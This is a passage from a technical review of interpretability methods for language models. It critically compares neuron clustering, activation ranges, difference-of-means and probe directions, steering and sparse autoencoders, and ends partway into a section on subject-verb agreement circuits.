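| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
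| GPT-2-small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column of scores, where PRISM has a clear lead on neurons. But choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even if all five are bad. In one of their own controls on GPT-2 XL, they gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These scored 0.52 on average, about chance, but the best of the five averaged 0.65, about the same as one description written for the right neuron (0.64). In a second control, Gemini described clusters of random sentences, and these descriptions scored 0.54 on average and 0.68 for the best of five.

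PRISM's gain in GPT-2 XL is therefore better measured against 0.65 than against the 0.64 from a single description, and PRISM's 0.85 is still well above 0.65. At least one of the five descriptions usually fits the neuron, but a typical one is no better than the older method's single description. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average of 0.52 is close to chance, and Kopf and colleagues did not run the controls on that model. A fairer test would also draw five descriptions from the older method and keep the best.

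Kopf and colleagues take the weak results for SAE units as further evidence that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE units. Their scoring may be partly responsible for these results. They count a pair as a success only if the new text gives a strictly higher activation. SAE units are inactive on most text, so both texts in a pair will often have an average activation of exactly zero, which counts as a failure. That would explain how the Gemma 2 units could score 0.43, below chance.

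An outside encoder measures the distance between passages without using anything about the neuron, so it can separate passages that give the neuron nearly the same input. If a neuron fires on the word "however", its passages may come from court rulings, match reports and recipes. An encoder that reads 512 tokens will tend to group them by subject, even though the neuron's input at "however" may be almost the same in all of them. The encoder can also merge passages that activate the neuron through different parts of its input. If a neuron responds to closing brackets through some parts and to the word "return" in code through others, the encoder may put both kinds of passage into one group about programming.

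The encoder also reads the words after the active token, even though they cannot have affected the neuron. Kopf and colleagues mark the active tokens for Gemini, which should improve the descriptions but does not change the groups, because the encoder has already determined them. One advantage of an outside encoder over neuron embeddings is that its groups do not depend on the axes of the residual stream.

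PRISM is slower, however, taking about nine minutes per unit on one GPU. At that rate, all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2-small would take about 230 days (calculated here), whereas Foote's clustering of the same neurons took a few hours.

*NeuronScope* clusters descriptions of the passages that activate a neuron, rather than the passages themselves. GPT-4o reads the neuron's strongest text segments and writes several broad explanations, then in a second call splits these into sentences that each state one condition, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, HDBSCAN groups them, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes one proposed meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites each meaning up to five times. Another language model uses each version to predict the neuron's activations, and the method keeps the version whose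 predictions correlate best with the real activations.

This procedure found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. The only numerical comparison is with the same procedure without rewriting, so it measures the benefit of better wording but not of separating the meanings.

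The number of meanings is also hard to interpret. One Llama neuron received three: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), cities linked to notable institutions or events, and any town or city in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality. The size of a cluster reflects how often GPT-4o mentioned a condition, which may differ from how often that condition activates the neuron.

### Sorting by activation strength

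A neuron's activation is a single number, but different meanings might still occupy different parts of its range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, develop this idea. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, like those of the residual stream, and not hidden units of an MLP layer. They use texts with known labels, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business or technology. For each coordinate and each class, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations and assign the class this range:

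μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a bell curve, the range contains almost 99% of them.

They tested the ranges by trying to make a model forget one class. In each model, they ranked the coordinates of the second-to-last layer by how strongly they respond to the class and selected the top 30% or 50%. They set these coordinates to zero either always or only when the value fell inside the class's range. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for the class they tried to erase and for the other classes:

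| Model and texts | Always zero: erased class | Always zero: other classes | Zero in range: erased class | Zero in range: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 | 16 | 85 | 6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81 | 15 | 78 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93 | 66 | 94 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia topics | 99 | 91 | 99 | 66 |

Zeroing the coordinates only inside the range erased the class about as well as always zeroing them, and did less damage elsewhere. It also disturbed Llama's text prediction less. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the news ranges and to 12.8 when the coordinates were always zero. In BERT, the two methods had almost the same effect on accuracy. Both lowered it by about 27 points on the erased news class and left it unchanged on the others.

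Activation strength therefore carries some information about the class, but the damage in Llama is still large, which suggests that the ranges overlap a great deal. If two classes have the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one class contains 93% of the other's activations. With means two standard deviations apart, it still contains 69% (both calculated here).

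Haider and colleagues also point out that the activations within each class nearly follow a bell curve. Features in random directions would too, so this is not evidence that a coordinate detects the class. Rotating the layer and repeating the analysis would show whether the original coordinates are special, but Haider and colleagues do not report this test.

A range also needs labels in advance, so it cannot reveal a meaning nobody has thought of. And it cannot separate two features that activate a neuron equally strongly, which is the case neuron embeddings address.

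Other evidence suggests that a neuron's weak activations are more mixed than its strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a judge model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a further passage belonged to. With each unit's strongest passages, neurons of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. With passages from the whole activation range, the neurons did noticeably worse. Kopf and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 when based on the top quarter of activations, the same as when based on the top 1%. Descriptions based on the lowest quarter scored 0.69, about the same as descriptions of random sentences.

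### Choosing the number of groups

The methods differ in how they decide how many groups a neuron has:

| Source and method | What it compares | Number of groups | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foote, neuron embeddings | Input vector times input weights | Follows from a distance threshold | GPT-2-small |
| O'Mahony and colleagues, concept vectors | Activity of the neuron's layer | Follows from a distance threshold | Inception V3 |
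| Dreyer and colleagues, PURE | Contributions of the layer below | Fixed, from 2 to 5 | ResNet-34, 50 and 101 |
| Kopf and colleagues, PRISM | Outside encoder's vectors for passages | Fixed at 5 | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, two sets of SAEs |
| *NeuronScope* | Outside encoder's vectors for descriptions | Set by HDBSCAN | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B |
| Haider and colleagues, activation ranges | Activation strength | One per labelled class | BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B |
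| Shabalin and Piotrowski, k-means baseline | Activity of other neurons in the layer | Fixed at 16 | Gemma 3 4B |

K-means with a fixed number of clusters also splits the inputs of a monosemantic neuron. If a neuron has one meaning and its examples are spread evenly along a line of length 1, the average distance between two examples is 0.33. K-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle, and the average distance is then 0.17 within a cluster and 0.50 between clusters (calculated here). The clusters look well separated although the neuron has only one meaning, so separation alone does not show that a neuron is polysemantic. Two methods can still be compared fairly if they use the same number of clusters, as in the tests on ResNets.

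Dreyer and colleagues looked at how much splitting each neuron's examples into two groups improved their separation. In ResNet-50, most neurons improved somewhat, but only a few hundred of the 2,048 improved clearly more. They also found that using more groups made each group tighter but often moved the groups closer together, and concluded that most of the neurons are fairly monosemantic. Two groups can also be too few, as some neurons seemed to respond to three kinds of image.

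PRISM splits even a monosemantic neuron five ways, so Kopf and colleagues check afterwards whether the five descriptions agree. For one neuron, almost all of Gemini's descriptions mentioned units of time, which correctly suggests a single meaning. Their polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the descriptions. A low score means a more polysemantic neuron, but poor descriptions can also lower it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of a neuron were often almost as dissimilar as five random ones. The neurons may be very polysemantic, but descriptions that barely beat chance at predicting activations would give similar scores.

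Five groups may also fail to isolate a rare meaning. K-means minimises the total squared distance to the centres, and splitting a large group can reduce that total more than isolating a small one. Suppose 980 of 1,000 examples spread evenly along a line of length 1, the other 20 lie together further along it, and k-means makes two groups. It isolates the 20 only if they are more than about 2.1 from the middle of the large group (calculated here). Otherwise, cutting the large group roughly in half reduces the total more. Using five groups gives k-means more chances to isolate the 20, but the same trade-off applies to each extra group.

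Grouping by a distance threshold doesn't force a split, but the number of groups then depends on the threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues used a threshold of 15 for Inception V3. One neuron that responds to underwater scenes, some with scuba divers, has two groups for thresholds between about 14 and 17 and one group above that. The neuron for apples and sports keeps two groups from about 16 to 28, so its split depends much less on the researcher's choice. Reporting this range for each neuron would be more informative than reporting the number of groups. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, but that proportion also depends on the threshold, so it does not directly contradict the findings for ResNet-50.

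### Testing whether the groups are distinct

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a reader could tell such groups apart, using 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they took up to 4,096 contexts in which it fired strongly and described each context by the activations of the other neurons in the layer, excluding the eight most frequently active. They then sorted the contexts into 16 clusters with k-means. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw ten contexts from each of two clusters and had to assign another context to one of them. Guessing would be right half the time.

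They compared k-means with transcoders, whose features can also divide up a neuron's contexts. They matched each transcoder feature to the neuron with the most similar weights, then assigned each of a neuron's contexts to the most active feature matched to that neuron.

| How they formed the clusters | Judge sees contexts from the clusters | Judge sees contexts from related neurons |
|---|---|---|
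| K-means, 16 clusters | 93% | 76% |
| Their standard transcoder | 94% | 73% |
| Their three modified transcoders | 92–93% | 60–66% |
| Two publicly available transcoders | 79–87% | 65–69% |

Plain k-means, which needs no training of a separate network, did about as well as the best transcoders. In the second test, the judge saw the strongest contexts of the four other neurons most closely related to each cluster, instead of the cluster's own contexts. K-means did best, followed by the standard transcoder. This result surprised Shabalin and Piotrowski, and it suggests that the activity of a few other neurons often indicates which kind of context a neuron is responding to.

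The 93% shows that the clusters are recognisable, but not that each one is a separate meaning, since several of the 16 clusters may share a meaning. If a neuron had two equally common meanings with eight clusters each, 47% of random pairs would come from the same meaning, and a judge who could tell only the meanings apart would be right at most 77% of the time. With four equally common meanings of four clusters each, the limit would be 90% (calculated here). Either these neurons typically have more than four meanings, or the judge used smaller differences, such as which word appears in the context.

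The test also doesn't show whether the clusters are specific to the neuron, because the clustering doesn't use the neuron's weights. Similar contexts produce similar activity across a layer, so k-means would probably find recognisable groups in contexts that have nothing to do with the neuron. A useful control would be to cluster 4,096 random contexts in the same way and give them to the same judge. If the judge also scored about 93% on those, the result would reflect the layer more than its polysemantic neurons.

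## Finding directions in the residual stream

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the activity of a whole layer to sort the inputs of one neuron. In population-level analysis, researchers study the residual stream without singling out a neuron. They record its vector h for many inputs and look for a direction d such that d · h tracks how strongly some property is present. They can pick a property in advance and find its direction from labelled examples, or train a sparse autoencoder to find directions without labels and then work out what each one represents.

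### Difference of means

The simplest method needs two sets of prompts, one with the property and one without. Let μ₊ be the average stream vector over the first set at a chosen layer, and μ₋ the average over the second. The direction is the difference between them, scaled to length one:

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Take an invented stream with three dimensions and six sentences that end in the word "bank":

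| Sentences about | Stream vectors at "bank" | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Money | (3, 1, 2), (2, 2, 0), (4, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Rivers | (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |

The difference between the means is (3, −1, 0), which has length 3.16, so d is about (0.95, −0.32, 0). The third coordinate is 0 because it has the same average in both sets. Along d, the money sentences average 2.53 and the river sentences −0.63, with a midpoint of 0.95. A new sentence with h = (2, 1, 3) scores 1.58, which is on the money side of the midpoint.

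A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researcher didn't intend. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that in one dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A difference of means taken at the last token of these texts would partly be a direction for punctuation.

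The direction also depends on the layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 language models, using 250 pairs of sentences per concept. Henry divided each model's depth into stretches in which the two sets of sentences move apart and then closer together again. The cosine similarity between the directions at the first and last layers of the main stretch averaged only 0.285, while estimation noise alone would have lowered it to about 0.97. Researchers therefore have to say which layer a direction comes from.

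The second version of Henry's single-author preprint withdraws several claims from the first and corrects one about the best layer to use. Directions taken just after such a stretch separated the concepts better than directions taken at the peak in 69% of 493 cases. But they beat directions from other layers of similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from using a later layer rather than from the end of the stretch in particular.

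### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its direction from the same two sets of vectors. It has a weight vector w and a bias b, and turns h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss over the examples, where the loss is −log p for an example with the property and −log(1 − p) for one without it, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction of w is the probe's estimate of the direction that represents the property.

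A probe can separate the sets better than a difference of means because it can learn to cancel irrelevant variation. Suppose the stream vector is h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, and n is an unrelated quantity that varies between prompts but has the same average in both sets. The difference of means gives the direction (1, 0), whose score, c + n, still varies with n. A probe can learn the weights (1, −1), whose score is c.

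The better detector, (1, −1), is worse for changing the property. Adding (1, 0) to h raises c by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding (1, −1) gives (c + 1 + n, n − 1), which raises c by 2 but also lowers the unrelated quantity n by 1 (calculated here). In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give this difference as a reason to use an SAE's decoder vectors as its features instead of its encoder weights. Similarly, a neuron's input weights detect a property, and its output weights change the residual stream.

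### Removing and adding a direction

A probe may detect a property that the model never uses. To find out whether later layers depend on a direction, researchers change the stream along it while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (d · h) d

Adding it, usually called steering, means

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. In the "bank" example, removing d from (2, 1, 3) gives (0.5, 1.5, 3), and adding it with α = 3 gives about (4.85, 0.05, 3).

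Removing the component along d sets the score to zero, which may not be a neutral value. In the example, zero is closer to the river average of −0.63 than to the money average of 2.53, so removal would make a money sentence look more like a river sentence. Setting the score to the midpoint of 0.95 avoids this.

The usual control is to repeat the intervention with random directions. Henry removed concept directions and measured how far apart the two sets of sentences remained. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions.

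Much of this gap probably follows from geometry. At the layer where d was computed, the two means differ only along d, so removing d makes the distance between them exactly zero. One layer later, the difference between the means points in a slightly different direction. Henry reports an average cosine of 0.83 across that step, where the comparison is informative. Removing a direction with that cosine still takes away 44% of the distance (calculated here). Removing a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions takes away almost none of it. Separation is measured on the activations, so a drop in it does not show that the model's predictions changed.

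### Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream

Sparse autoencoders were meant to remove the need for labels. Between 2023 and 2024, researchers scaled them from a one-layer model to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and some hoped to list every feature in a model. More recently, researchers have mostly compared them with simpler methods and checked whether their features are reproducible.

An SAE trained on the residual stream splits each vector into a sum:

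h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

As before, fᵢ is the activation of unit i and dᵢ is its direction. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE does not reconstruct.

To steer with an SAE, researchers set the activation of unit i to a chosen value α, rebuild the vector from the units and add e back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. This changes only unit i's term, so the result is h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ (calculated here). If fᵢ is 2 and α is 10, the intervention adds 8dᵢ to h. Steering with an SAE is thus the same operation as steering with a difference of means, except that the direction comes from a different source.

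Adding e back keeps the error from disturbing the experiment, but it also passes an unexplained part of the stream to later layers. If e contains part of a concept, removing every SAE unit for that concept leaves the concept partly in place.

A common measure of how much the error matters replaces h with its reconstruction and records the model's loss at predicting the next token. The score compares this loss with the normal loss and with the loss when h is replaced by zeros:

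score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the three losses are 12, 2.4 and 2, the score is 96%, even though a loss 0.4 higher means that the model gives the correct token about a third less probability on average (calculated here). The score is high because replacing the whole stream with zeros raises the loss so much.

By this measure, SAEs learn quickly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with up to 500 million tokens of activations. Reconstruction was modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and nearly the same with 25 or 50 million.

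### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE's activations are computed from h, so they cannot contain information that h lacks. But if the SAE has a separate unit for a property, its activations could make that property easier to find, especially when labelled data are scarce or faulty. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the SAE units whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those units alone. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on h.

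One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a set of baseline classifiers improved performance on 113 tasks. For each task, the researchers chose the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with up to half of the training labels flipped.

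One apparent success for SAEs depended on a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using only a prompt's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, while SAE probes using each unit's maximum over the whole prompt beat them on 19.6%. The second figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each one.

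A second group of tests changed the kind of input between training and testing. In one test, a single SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The unit did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, even though it fitted every English example.

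SAEs did better at exposing faulty data. One SAE unit that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the result differed from 25% of the labels. On these sentences, the unit matched the vote more often than a probe trained on h did, probably because the probe had partly learned the wrong labels. But the probe had also flagged many of the wrong labels, so an SAE was not needed to notice the problem.

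In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE units, so every concept had a unit that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. Some test passages were difficult because they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

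These are averages over two residual-stream layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
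| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE's main problem on detection was its descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the unit raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Detection was also easy, since counting words did about as well. The small differences near the top of the column are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the directions.

The probe detected concepts as well as a difference of means but scored less than half as high on steering, as one would expect if it had learned to cancel irrelevant variation. The direction trained for both tasks scored more than twice as high on steering as the difference of means. Its training included making the model more likely to write text containing the concept. A single direction can therefore change a model's output considerably, but neither averaging nor an SAE reliably finds the best one for steering.

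Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of the result. They matched SAE units of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs. On the same steering benchmark, these units came close to the published score of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weights, but prompting still did better. When they steered with 100 randomly chosen units, using the units' existing descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

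The two studies are compatible because they sampled units differently. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts widely from the SAE's catalogue, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a search over many units and tags. An SAE can contain some units that steer well even if a typical unit with a typical description does not. However, finding the best matches requires labelled data, and avoiding that requirement is one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

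Searching thousands of units for one that fits a label will also produce chance matches. To filter these out, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives each unit an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other units but no connection to the label. Only units that predict the label clearly better than their copies count as discoveries. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, this method selected 129 of the 512 most active units of an SAE on Pythia-70M's residual stream for the sentiment of film reviews. The copies are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, which fits SAE units poorly because they are often zero. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of units as noise or spurious correlation, but the test shows only that they were not selected for sentiment, and they may represent something else.

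Erasing a concept is one task where SAEs did better than the baseline. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to stop models recognising one class of text without affecting how they recognised the others. One of their methods weakens each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target class. If a value is three times as likely under that class as under all the others together, the method removes 75% of it. This method was more selective on SAE units than on the coordinates of the hidden state in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the chosen units to zero instead, SAEs were ahead in only 19 of 40. The coordinates are a weak baseline, because the axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Removing a difference-of-means direction for each class would be a stronger one.

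Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used SAE units to study how story-like a text is, a quality that is hard to describe in advance. They had short texts rated for this quality and selected residual-stream units whose average activation rose with the rating. They then set all the selected units to zero and measured how much worse each model predicted 394 other texts that people had rated.

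| Model | Units set to zero | Correlation of the damage with story ratings | Same number of random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 695 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,529 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

In Gemma and Llama, removing the units also made generated text less story-like and lowered scores on story completion, without a comparable loss on science questions. The models therefore use these directions when they process stories. Removing random units is a limited control, because most SAE units are inactive on most text, so a random set removes much less activity than a set chosen for high activation on stories. Random units with similar average activity would be a better comparison. The study also gives evidence only about sets of hundreds or thousands of units, not about what any single unit does.

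### Features that change with the training run

If an SAE recovered the features that a model really uses, training it again should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the units of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

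SAEs with 32,768 units on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units, and SAEs with 131,072 units on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's units appeared in none of the other eight. These SAEs were all trained on MLP layers, so the percentages do not carry over directly to the residual stream. SAEs on the residual stream overlapped even less than those on MLP layers in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

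Many of the units that appeared in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest available unit in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

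Agreement between SAEs fell as Paulo and Belrose added units and rose with longer training. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed more than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest units. Ghosh and colleagues found that the amount of training data also matters. They trained one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream and compared its features with those of a version trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of features closely matched, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already good at 5 million tokens, so a low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE's features have stabilized.

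Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

Two SAEs can learn different individual directions and still describe the same part of the stream. For example, three directions in a plane, 120° apart, can represent any point in the plane with positive activations. They still can if all three are rotated by 60°, but each new direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old one (calculated here), so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work supports this picture, finding that different SAEs span similar spaces and that unstable units cluster in small subspaces that reappear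 from run to run. It also found that these units contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. The subspace may therefore be more reliable to study than the individual directions in it.

The number of features an SAE learns also depends on its size, because larger SAEs split the features of smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a second SAE was trained on the directions of the first and broke them down into even more specific ones. There is no particular size at which the features become basic.

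Feature absorption is a more awkward failure, because a unit with a sensible description misses some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one unit for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general unit should be active on "lion" but may not be, because leaving it inactive lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are at right angles and both are present with strength 1. Two separate units have a total activity of 2. If the "lion" unit instead uses the combined direction, it reconstructs the same vector alone with an activity of 1.41 (calculated here), so the penalty is lower.

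Removing the general unit to erase information about the first letter would then leave that information intact for "lion". More training data does not reliably solve this problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on at most a tenth of the data often had less absorption than the version trained on all of it.

### The neurons that write and read a direction

Because the stream is a running sum, the score along d splits exactly into contributions from earlier layers:

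d · h = d · (starting vector) + Σ d · (attention outputs) + Σ aⱼ (d · vⱼ) + a constant

The last sum runs over all neurons in earlier layers, with activations aⱼ and output weights vⱼ. One neuron with an activation of 4 and d · vⱼ = 0.5 contributes 2 to the score, and twenty neurons that contribute 0.1 each also add up to 2. Difference of means, probes and SAEs use only the total, so they give the same direction in both cases. Finding which neurons contributed requires computing the separate terms, and part of the score may come from attention heads or the token's starting vector.

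A complete list of neurons' contributions to a direction d would not explain why each neuron fired. A polysemantic neuron may write along d whenever any of its features is present, including features unrelated to the concept d represents. Sorting the inputs that activate the neuron could reveal this, which d alone cannot do.

Finding a direction d also doesn't show which later neurons read it. Ignoring layer normalisation, removing d changes a later neuron's weighted sum by −(d · h)(w · d), where w is the neuron's input weights. GPT-2-small has 18,432 neurons after the sixth of its 12 blocks. Even unrelated vectors overlap a little, so nearly all of these neurons read d at least slightly. If removing d changes the output, something downstream uses the direction, but the effect could come from a few neurons that depend on it strongly, from thousands that barely do, or from attention heads.

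The small overlaps may also help explain why steering has side effects. With a large α, a direction pushes on many neurons unrelated to the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", and Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions, whichever method supplied the direction.

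## Direct comparisons of neurons and learned features

Researchers have mostly used different tests for methods that sort a neuron's inputs and methods that find directions, but some experiments score neurons and learned features on the same test. Most of these compare neurons with an SAE or transcoder trained on the same MLP layer, and few include the residual stream. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether an MLP layer needs a learned dictionary (the set of units and directions that an SAE or transcoder learns), and weaker evidence about whether neurons could replace directions in the residual stream.

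*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared online in 2024, made an early comparison between MLP neurons and features from SAEs trained on the residual stream. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features and found the neurons much less interpretable, because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Automated ratings gave the same result.

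Part of this gap may come from weak activations. A typical neuron is slightly active on most tokens, but an SAE's training pushes most of its activations to zero. A fairer comparison would also let only a few neurons be active at a time.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated an MLP layer as a ready-made dictionary, with each neuron as a unit and its output weights as the unit's direction. In one version, they kept only the ten largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. They then ran neurons, SAEs and transcoders through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. The SAEs were trained on the outputs of MLP layers. These are average scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

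| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a description predict when the unit is active? | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Can a few units detect a given property? | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Do units separate properties that usually occur together? | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
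| Share of the layer's output explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons raised the score for descriptions from 0.71 to 0.77, close to the SAE's 0.78. In layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the same change raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the SAE. Weak activations seem to account for most of the neurons' disadvantage on this test. However, the ten strongest neurons explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

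Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have a very limited advantage, but the untrained network's scores show that some of the tests are weak. That network detected properties better than the ten strongest neurons did and had almost no feature absorption. The neurons' perfect absorption score therefore doesn't show that they represent concepts cleanly.

Another test had a similar problem. It measured whether an intervention could change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Interventions with SAEs left the other facts unchanged 98.5% of the time, and interventions with neurons did so 95.2% of the time. But they changed the intended fact in only about 0.2% of attempts with SAEs and 1.2% with neurons, and an intervention that changes almost nothing will leave the other facts unchanged.

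The SAE scored four times as high as the neurons on separating properties that usually occur together, such as gender and profession. Ye and colleagues warn that this score is very unstable.

One of the researchers also rated 50 random units of each kind using each unit's top ten passages, without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the thresholded version, 15 SAE units and 27 transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from features that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. Between 8 and 11 units in every group had a broader meaning, such as a topic.

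### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues counted how many units of each kind are needed to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, rather than rating how easy the units are to describe. A unit can be easy to describe and still play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. The sentences follow four templates, some of which put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. The procedure has four steps:

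1. On 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, compute an attribution score for each unit's effect on m.
2. Keep the k units with the highest scores. These are the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, replace the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average and measure m.
4. Do the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations with their averages and leaving the other units alone.

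Two numbers then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with no units working) / (m of the full model − m with no units working)

completeness = (m with everything but the circuit working − m with no units working) / (m of the full model − m with no units working)

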